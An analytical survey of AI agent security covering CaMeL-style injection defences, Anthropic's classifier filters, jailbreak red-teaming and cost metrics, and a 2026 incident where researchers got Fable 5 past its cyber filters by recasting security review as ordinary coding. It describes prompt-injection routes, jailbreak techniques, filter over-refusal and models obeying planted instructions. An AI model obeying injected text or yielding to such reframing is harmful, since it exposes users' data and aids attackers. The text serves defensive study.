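CaMeL and similar designs control an agent's actions but don't judge whether a text is harmful. If a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to the boss, an instruction planted in the calendar can't change the recipient or add a second e-mail, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the instruction can rewrite the body of the message in any way. CapLite has the same gap, so Xu and colleagues left one of AgentDojo's malicious goals, making the agent include a certain sentence in its final answer, out of their attack count. Jailbreaks are also outside the guarantee, because CaMeL trusts the user's request and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also lists trust in the initial prompt among CaMeL's gaps.

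A guarantee also depends on the policy. CaMeL enforces the rules it is given, and people have to write them and keep them up to date. Letting the agent's model do this is risky. With Progent, the permissions that models wrote allowed successful attacks on 14 of the 15 models, even though they blocked 25% to 77% of the agents' attempts to change something. Using a larger model didn't help in the Qwen3 family, where the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest. The larger models followed injected instructions more readily, and the permissions they wrote didn't offset this.

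Software that enforces a correct policy can still leak data. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in how CaMeL tracks data. In one, a program sets a public flag to "rich" and changes it only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the interpreter skips that step and never marks the flag as depending on the balance. A later step can then send an e-mail if the flag still reads "rich", which reveals that the balance is high. In the other, CaMeL runs a program again after the policy blocks it. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and an attacker who can cause enough repetitions can learn all of it. The attacker can't use a planted instruction to write such a program, so the attack needs a plan that already has the right structure.

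Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language for agents. They proved in Lean, a proof checker, that the results of a program in this language can't leak protected information except through explicit exceptions, which a reviewer can inspect. The proof doesn't rule out leaks through whether the program finishes. On the banking tasks, attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 runs of their agent.

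Many of these designs send doubtful cases to the user, and users get tired. Willison warns that people who must constantly approve actions start approving everything, and mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing e-mail while jet-lagged. Meta names the same danger, as do Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. Better data tracking can reduce the number of questions. FIDES, introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), follows untrusted data through an agent's work and hides it from the planning model where possible. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that a basic agent needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many approvals as agents with this kind of tracking to complete the same share of tasks. These studies did not measure how carefully people read the remaining questions.

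### Whether guarantees escape the attack-first approach

A guarantee changes what researchers have to test, because a low attack success rate can't establish one. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attacks against GPT-5.5 without any defence and with CaMeL, and none succeeded in either case. Researchers need an argument about the systems' structure to show that CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how well GPT-5.5 recognises an injection. Such an argument also covers future attacks within the threat model.

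But known attacks have largely determined the threat models behind these guarantees. Researchers certify classifiers against small changes because early attacks made small changes. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that attack strings are fragile, as GCG's are. CaMeL's tags are designed to stop a specific attack on the dual LLM pattern, in which the attacker replaces an address. CaMeL's successors also respond to specific attacks.

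Peters-Gill and colleagues found an attack on groups of agents that each run CaMeL. A user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains a planted instruction. The coordinator includes the summary in its request to a third agent, which treats the whole request as coming from a trusted user and adds a step that e-mails the applicants' data to an outsider. The group is insecure even though every agent follows CaMeL's rules. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with a single untrusted source has this weakness. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't read. Across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and none with multi-CaMeL.

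Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen present a harder problem, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every likely situation in advance. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo, and the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add steps to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent follows, which the researchers call branch steering. For instance, if the plan includes a click to close cookie notices, the agent may click an advertisement that looks like one. In October 2026, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* proposed a defence that fixes the permitted websites and tools for each branch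 and asks the user for critical values before work begins.

Attack research still determines what researchers work on, but an attack on a guarantee is more informative than another attack on a filter. A new phrasing that gets past a filter shows little more than that the filter has a gap. Each of the attacks on CaMeL identified a route that its threat model had left out, so designers could close the whole route instead of blocking one text. Herley's argument implies that attacks can't show that a guarantee covers too much. Only measurements of lost work and higher costs give designers a reason to narrow it.

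Guarantees also don't always carry over to new settings. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach to agents that run shell commands and found no clear reduction in successful attacks, though the result applies only to that adaptation. Developers therefore have to test an implementation even when they trust its design. Xu and colleagues tested CapLite with attacks aimed at its own rules. In one, they planted a record that matched the user's description of the item to act on. This attack succeeded in none of 104 runs against CapLite, in two against CaMeL and in 49 without a defence.

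### Adoption

By late 2026, more public evidence existed on how these defences performed on benchmarks than on how they performed in products. Companies had mostly published principles. Meta developed the Rule of Two to protect its own users and systems, and OpenAI's August guide, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), tells security teams to check whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. Researchers have meanwhile tried to make the stricter designs easier to use. CaMeLoT checks a plan before any tool runs. If the plan would disconnect a company computer without the required approval, it fails at once and the planner can add the missing step.

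For now, the agents people most want may be the hardest to fit into these designs. Meta gives the example of an agent that works in the background, where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta hopes other AI systems will eventually supervise such agents, but security would then depend again on whether an attacker can fool a model.

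## Measuring a safeguard by the effort needed to break it

CaMeL and similar designs don't stop jailbreaks, because they treat the user's instructions as trusted. Companies that offer chatbots to the public therefore still depend on safety training and filters, which a determined attacker can usually get past. Since 2025, some companies and outside testers have accepted this and begun to measure how many hours or dollars it takes to break a safeguard.

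Researchers mostly measure the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A person without scientific training who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. A universal jailbreak, which works nearly every time, might help such a person, but a trick that works once hardly would.

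### Filters built from written rules

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic describe two filters that guard the company's model, Claude. The developers start with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemistry, the list allows explanations of household chemicals and blocks advice on purifying restricted ones. A language model without safety training then writes many requests and answers of each kind. The developers have these translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the filters on the results. One filter checks the user's input. The other checks Claude's answer as it appears, estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate gets too high.

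The rules describe content instead of attacks, so the developers can cover a new danger by adding a rule and generating new training data. But they still use known jailbreak techniques to produce some of that data, so this defence also builds on earlier attack research.

To test a prototype, the company invited 405 people to attack it over two months, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to make it answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that got all ten answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with one technique. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than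 six questions, but none contained more than five answers that met a stricter standard requiring full detail.

This result is less impressive than it looks from the hours alone, because the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary requests to Claude. The grading introduced errors in both directions. Many of the best reports relied on rewording a question until it was nearly innocent, or on collecting points with very long answers, so they exaggerated what an attacker could learn. On the other hand, Sharma and colleagues left out one report of an attack that seemed to succeed completely. The attack exploited a programming error that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the filter was triggered. The error wasn't in the filter itself, but a real attacker could have used it just as well.

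A revised version, trained only to block chemical weapons content, was much more practical. It increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It also blocked 95% of a collection of machine-generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for Claude alone. The thousands of hours of testing were done on the prototype, although people often quote them alongside the revised version's costs. When the paper appeared, no paid human testers had attacked the revised version.

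### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past its filters. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for the first five days, but in the last two, four participants got all eight answers. The company judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Another technique was borderline because its inventor had to supply parts of one answer. The company paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

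Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate users who kept setting them off. Both points are fair, but a real attacker can take longer than a week and doesn't have to tell the company what worked. The challenge showed that the filters don't stop all universal jailbreaks, but it didn't disprove the claim that such jailbreaks are hard to find.

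Willison was disappointed that the paid test had aimed only at universal jailbreaks, because a technique that gets answers to some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues partly address this with a simple model of a multi-step weapons project, which they present only as an illustration. The attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the same rate as their most successful tester. If ten steps all need detailed answers and the chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, chance of getting all ten. These assumptions favour the defender, because an attacker who fails at one step can try again, consult a textbook or ask another company's model.

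### Cheaper filters and fewer flaws

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text, or have Claude answer in disguised language that a filter couldn't understand without seeing the question. Such attacks make Claude less capable. Its score on a difficult science exam fell from 74% to 49% under one and to 32% under another. But the gap between the two lower scores suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce Claude's capability less.

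The researchers therefore built a filter that reads the question and the answer together. To reduce computation, they later added a probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers Claude already computes while writing. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger filter.

The table compares four versions and gives the compute each uses relative to the oldest. A serious flaw is a technique that got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail.

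| Version | Computing cost | Testers' attempts | Serious flaws found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One filter for question and answer | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large filter | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain. If the newest version were as weak as the oldest, testers would expect to find 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that the newest version is stronger than the third is weaker still, because equally good filters would produce such a result almost half the time.

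Testers spent about 1,736 hours in total on the newest version of the safeguard, and the person who found its one serious flaw needed 30. The total is the better estimate of the time a typical attacker would need, because it includes everyone who failed. Reports of "time to jailbreak" often give only the time taken by a skilled or lucky attacker who succeeded, which makes a safeguard look weaker than it is against most attackers.

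### What failed attempts can prove

The formula for repeated tries, which showed earlier how success rates grow, also shows what patience is worth to an attacker. If each try succeeds with probability 1% and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

A filter that stops 99% of attempts will therefore probably fail against anyone who can afford 300 of them.

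A tester whose 300 tries have all failed can use the same calculation in reverse. A success rate of 1% would produce such a run of failures only 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. For n failures in a row, the limit is

$$p < \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three.

This also limits how high a cost a tester can demonstrate. If each try costs c dollars, the average cost of a success is c/p. After n failures p is below 3/n, so the average cost is at least cn/3, a third of what the tester has spent. To show that a jailbreak costs at least $1 million, a tester would have to spend about $3 million on failed attacks. By the same reasoning, the 4,720 hours spent without success on the first prototype support a claim of roughly 1,600 hours per universal jailbreak.

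This holds only for one kind of attack with a fixed success rate. If 300 role-playing prompts fail, we learn little about whether prompts in code would also fail. Attackers also learn from earlier attempts, as Jain and colleagues found, so a long run of failures may end once somebody has the right idea.

### Expert hours

Government testers have measured effort by how long experts take to break a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests on models released up to October 2025. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. According to Computer Weekly, the time increased from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations.

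The fortyfold increase comes from one pair of models and one subject, and the UK AI Security Institute says the trend holds only for certain models and kinds of request. Several hours is little time for a determined attacker, but it is enough to put off casual users and gives a company time to notice repeated attempts. Xander Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the leading companies, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team had broken every model, but that the work had become much harder.

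### A price in dollars

In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI published a ranking of safeguards by the price of breaking them. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as fictional scenarios, invented personas and ways of encoding text, mostly from papers, forums and public code. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker put together 500 more.

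They tried each combination on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They began with eight requests per area and continued only with combinations that worked on at least half of them. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in an area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
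|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The difference between the two pairs of models is too large for chance or scoring errors to explain. A hand check of 600 replies found that the automatic judges had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the true number of successful attacks is probably higher. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

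The $58 figure is the total spent on attacking Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 jailbreaks found, but an attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. When Timm and colleagues allowed for this, they estimated $102 to $206 for each area in which Grok 4.5 had failed. If the attacker also skipped the quick first test on eight requests, the estimates rose to between $719 and $954. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break under every method, but the choice of method can change which area looks weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyber attacks and calls this Grok's weakest area, but in the more careful estimates cyber is the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok failed. The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for harmful information in "every domain", although the technical report found no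 universal jailbreak in biology for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The $14,200 is a lower limit that comes from the rule of three. It is the same for both unbroken models, and for biology on the two weaker ones, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any one safeguard. By the same rule, 1,000 failures show that fewer than about 0.3% of the random combinations work. There are more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

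FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues write that these can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but were too expensive to run on this scale. The result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried. Claims limited in this way failed for the twelve defences of 2025, although FAR.AI states the restriction openly. The restriction matters because other attacks may still succeed. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the older GPT-5.5 either, but the UK institute's experts had already found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the two tests, or the experts may have used methods that FAR.AI left out.

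### Models from autumn 2026

For its autumn model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a refusal rate rather than the effort needed to break the model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, but those were different attacks on the complete service with its filters, whereas OpenAI presents its figure as a measure of the model's own training. OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier tests and attacked it with its latest automated methods. A refusal rate from such tests shows that the new model resists the same attacks better than the old one, but it doesn't measure how long a new attack would take to find.

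Rankings can go out of date within months. In August, F5 (2026), which sells security products, also put Claude Fable 5 at the top of its own index and Grok 4.5 at the bottom among the newly added models. A later version, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks the newer Grok 4.7 third.

### People and AI agents as attackers

The effort needed to break a safeguard depends heavily on who is trying. A public challenge attracts many people with different ideas, but most of them have little at stake. The paid test of the first Anthropic prototype cost $95,000 in rewards, or about $20 for each estimated hour, which is low pay for expert work. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks. Cunningham and colleagues provide the best evidence that skill matters. Participants in their reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the version with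 a small and a large filter, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

In FAR.AI's results, a combination chosen by the expert was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But random search succeeded most often in the same areas as the expert. An automated test that takes little effort can therefore identify which safeguards are weak, though it will underestimate how weak they are.

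AI agents can increasingly supply the expertise as well, although those in AutoAdvExBench could not yet break most real image defences. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied jailbreaks in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test were better attackers, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target outscored the attacker.

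Panfilov and colleagues forecast from this pattern that human attackers will become less effective as models improve, because human ability stays about the same. This is plausible for people working alone with a chat window, but less convincing for people who use AI tools, since their attacks improve along with the models. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that better open models will endanger systems already in use. A few older Llama models resisted attacks much better than their test scores predicted, so safety training can matter as much as general ability.

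Automating an attack replaces wages with computing costs. The benchmark Adversarial Cost to Exploit measures these costs by letting an AI attacker work on an agent and adding up what the attack costs. According to AInauten, breaking Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $10.21 on average, compared with $1.15 for GPT-5.4 Nano and less than a dollar for each of four other inexpensive models. *Risk Under Pressure* proposes counting the attacker's computing operations instead, because two attacks with the same number of tries can differ by orders of magnitude in the computation they use. Unlike a dollar price, a count of operations also stays the same when computing gets cheaper.

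Attackers can also do the hardest part of the search on another model, where the target's owner can't detect it. CyberScoop's September podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* discusses jailbreaks that people found on small open models and that then worked on leading commercial systems. But defenders can automate too. OpenAI used automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks and extend GPT-5.6's filters to cover them. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI head Adam Gleave was until recently rather pessimistic about defences of this kind but has become more hopeful.

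### The case for independent testing

Automated attacks that take little effort to run make it practical for outsiders to test every major model in the same way. Companies usually compare a new model with their own previous one, on tests they have chosen, so customers can't tell whose safeguards are stronger. FAR.AI's comparison showed how the safeguards ranked against one set of attacks. It also revealed a problem that no company's own tests could show, which is that an attacker refused by one model can move on to another. An attacker who doesn't need a particular model only has to break whichever one takes the least effort among those capable enough for the job.

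Outside testers still depend on the companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that researchers who discover a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to report it, and call for a system like the one for ordinary software flaws. Gleave's organisation would benefit from such a system, but the complaint does not depend on that. Testers also vary in how independent they are. FAR.AI and the UK institute had both tested versions of Anthropic's filters, and Cunningham and colleagues thank them for it.

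Any estimate of the effort needed to break a safeguard is hard to check when the system is closed. FAR.AI tested the models in two separate weeks, and the companies may have changed their filters since. For safety reasons, FAR.AI also withheld details of the successful jailbreaks from the public report, though governments, AI developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version. Somebody who repeats the test and gets a different estimate may have found an error or may be attacking a different system.

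### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI's prices include the charge for each query but not the work of building the toolkit or the risk that a company notices the attacks and closes the account. The $58 figure is therefore too low for an attacker who starts from nothing, and too high for one who finds a finished jailbreak online and doesn't have to search for one. Timm and colleagues expect companies to block the exact wording of widely shared jailbreaks, so a copied prompt may soon stop working. But the idea behind it often still works in a new form, and they made most of their building blocks by reworking ideas in this way. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore lower the price of an attack permanently, even if the company reacts quickly.

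As Gaynor argued, whether a safeguard is good enough depends on what a break is worth to the attacker, so we cannot judge this from the price alone. A cost of $14,000 would deter most people who are merely curious, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

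## The Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

In June 2026 a report of a single jailbreak led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models three days after their release. Anthropic then switched both off for everyone. The company had never claimed that its safeguards would stop every jailbreak, and the parties never publicly agreed on how dangerous this one was.

### From release to ban and back

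Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block dangerous cyber requests. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's aim as making jailbreaks either narrow or very difficult to produce, and catching successful ones through monitoring.

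Within two days, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to do some of the work its filters were supposed to block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed from interviews with people on several sides. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

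Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. This type of letter notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off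 both models for all customers.

Two and a half weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an extra filter.

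### What the researchers found

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who read it at Anthropic's request. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the work as an ordinary programming task. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

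Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This may be one of the scripts Moussouris describes, since testing a repair can mean trying the attack it should stop. In a follow-up post, Anthropic lists finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk work, much of which Fable 5 blocks only as a precaution. It lists exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should refuse. By this list, most of what Amazon obtained was low-risk, but the demonstration seems to be high-risk. Anthropic nevertheless called all of it "routine defensive cybersecurity work".

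### How serious it was

Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a copy of the letter. Officials told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and a source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026), which reported the hearing, gives no details of what the evaluation found. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that their review was not needed.

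The government was not a neutral judge of Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Some observers saw the ban as further punishment. But Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then, Anthropic had extended Mythos access to about 50 organisations beyond those officials had approved. Amazon's report may therefore have triggered the order without being its main cause.

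Amazon has said little. A spokesperson said governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the White House's request. According to GeekWire, Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate. It also sells cloud services to governments, which gave it a reason to report what it found. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all leading models, a concern that an order against one company does little to address.

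Anthropic had the most to lose, because it had filed to go public and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Its best evidence is a comparison of Fable 5 with less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws Fable 5 had found. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

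If those results are right, Amazon's researchers obtained nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. But the comparison covers only the flaws in the report, which were already known or planted on purpose. People feared Mythos because it can find flaws that other models miss. If the same rewording also worked on code with flaws of that kind, the technique would be far more useful to an attacker than the demonstration suggests. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison doesn't test the technique on such code.

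Moussouris denies that the researchers got round a safeguard. She argues that defenders must be able to ask a model to repair code, explain the repair and test it, and that a company can't remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. She told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that Anthropic chose her as a reviewer but did not pay her. She already had a firm view of export controls, having spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work from earlier ones. The administration distrusted her for other reasons. In a later article, Kahn cites an unnamed source who told Axios that officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

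About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris notes that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is evidence of their views on the models, not on the finding. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Anthropic disagrees with these supporters and says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model.

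Other outsiders were less sure that the finding was harmless. Ben Hayum's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the think tank CNAS released on 26 June, before Anthropic published its comparison, calls the severity "contested". Hayum adds that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. He doesn't call this jailbreak universal, so his account doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal one. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, simply noted that the restriction on cyberattacks had lasted only days.

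Schneier and Moussouris can both be right, because people can get past a filter without gaining anything dangerous. Earlier papers that counted useless replies as successful jailbreaks had blurred the difference between the two. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic had claimed only that jailbreaks would be narrow or expensive, and Amazon's report did not refute that claim.

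The officials' standard may also be impossible to meet. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published that same month by Apostol Vassilev of the standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

### The 99% figure

To get Fable 5 back into use, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

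Anthropic limits the figure to "the specific technique described in the Amazon report". Somebody who repeats what Amazon did will now nearly always fail, but the figure doesn't cover techniques that disguise a request in some other way. R2D2, for example, resisted the attack it was trained on but not a differently structured prompt. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of trials or explain how much the testers varied the requests, so the figure could come from a few hundred near-copies or from a wide range of paraphrases.

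The classifier presumably covers a broader class of requests than those that use Amazon's wording. Anthropic admits that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and a filter that recognised only a few phrases would rarely interrupt ordinary programmers. Only an adaptive test could measure how many harmful requests the classifier catches.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the ban, so its praise carries some weight. But it covers the old safeguards as well as the new ones, so it is poor evidence that the new classifier made much difference. FAR.AI's price-based tests in July, summarised in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, are better evidence about other techniques, but only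 those FAR.AI tried.

When the classifier blocks Fable 5, Opus 4.8 takes over, and Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. A user who repeats Amazon's technique might therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards intervene. The classifier would be most useful on harder code, where Fable 5 might find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss. The 99% figure doesn't show how well the classifier works on such code.

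The fix made Fable 5 less useful for defensive work. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would do this, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she says that it did. She also argues that other US companies now have a reason to make their filters oversensitive, to avoid similar orders. When Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 for research papers on jailbreaks, the request triggered its filters and Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic's researchers had published refusal rates for earlier filters, but the company's announcement gives no figure for the increase in false alarms, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

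### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that companies and governments need a common way to rate jailbreaks. It drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to find its level.

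| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skill and many tries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

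A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise if, for instance, the jailbreak exposes a serious new flaw in widely used software or no quick fix exists. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's examples at the top of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

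Another example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that many Java programs use. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw when it first came to light in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have given attackers something valuable then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same finding gives attackers no capability gain and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.

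The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which inspired the scale, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. NIST gave Log4Shell a 10 (Beraud, 2024). FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* uses base metrics for qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time and separate threat metrics for what changes, so a base score doesn't fall when attackers find other tools. The CJS scale instead measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, so its ratings go out of date as other models improve.

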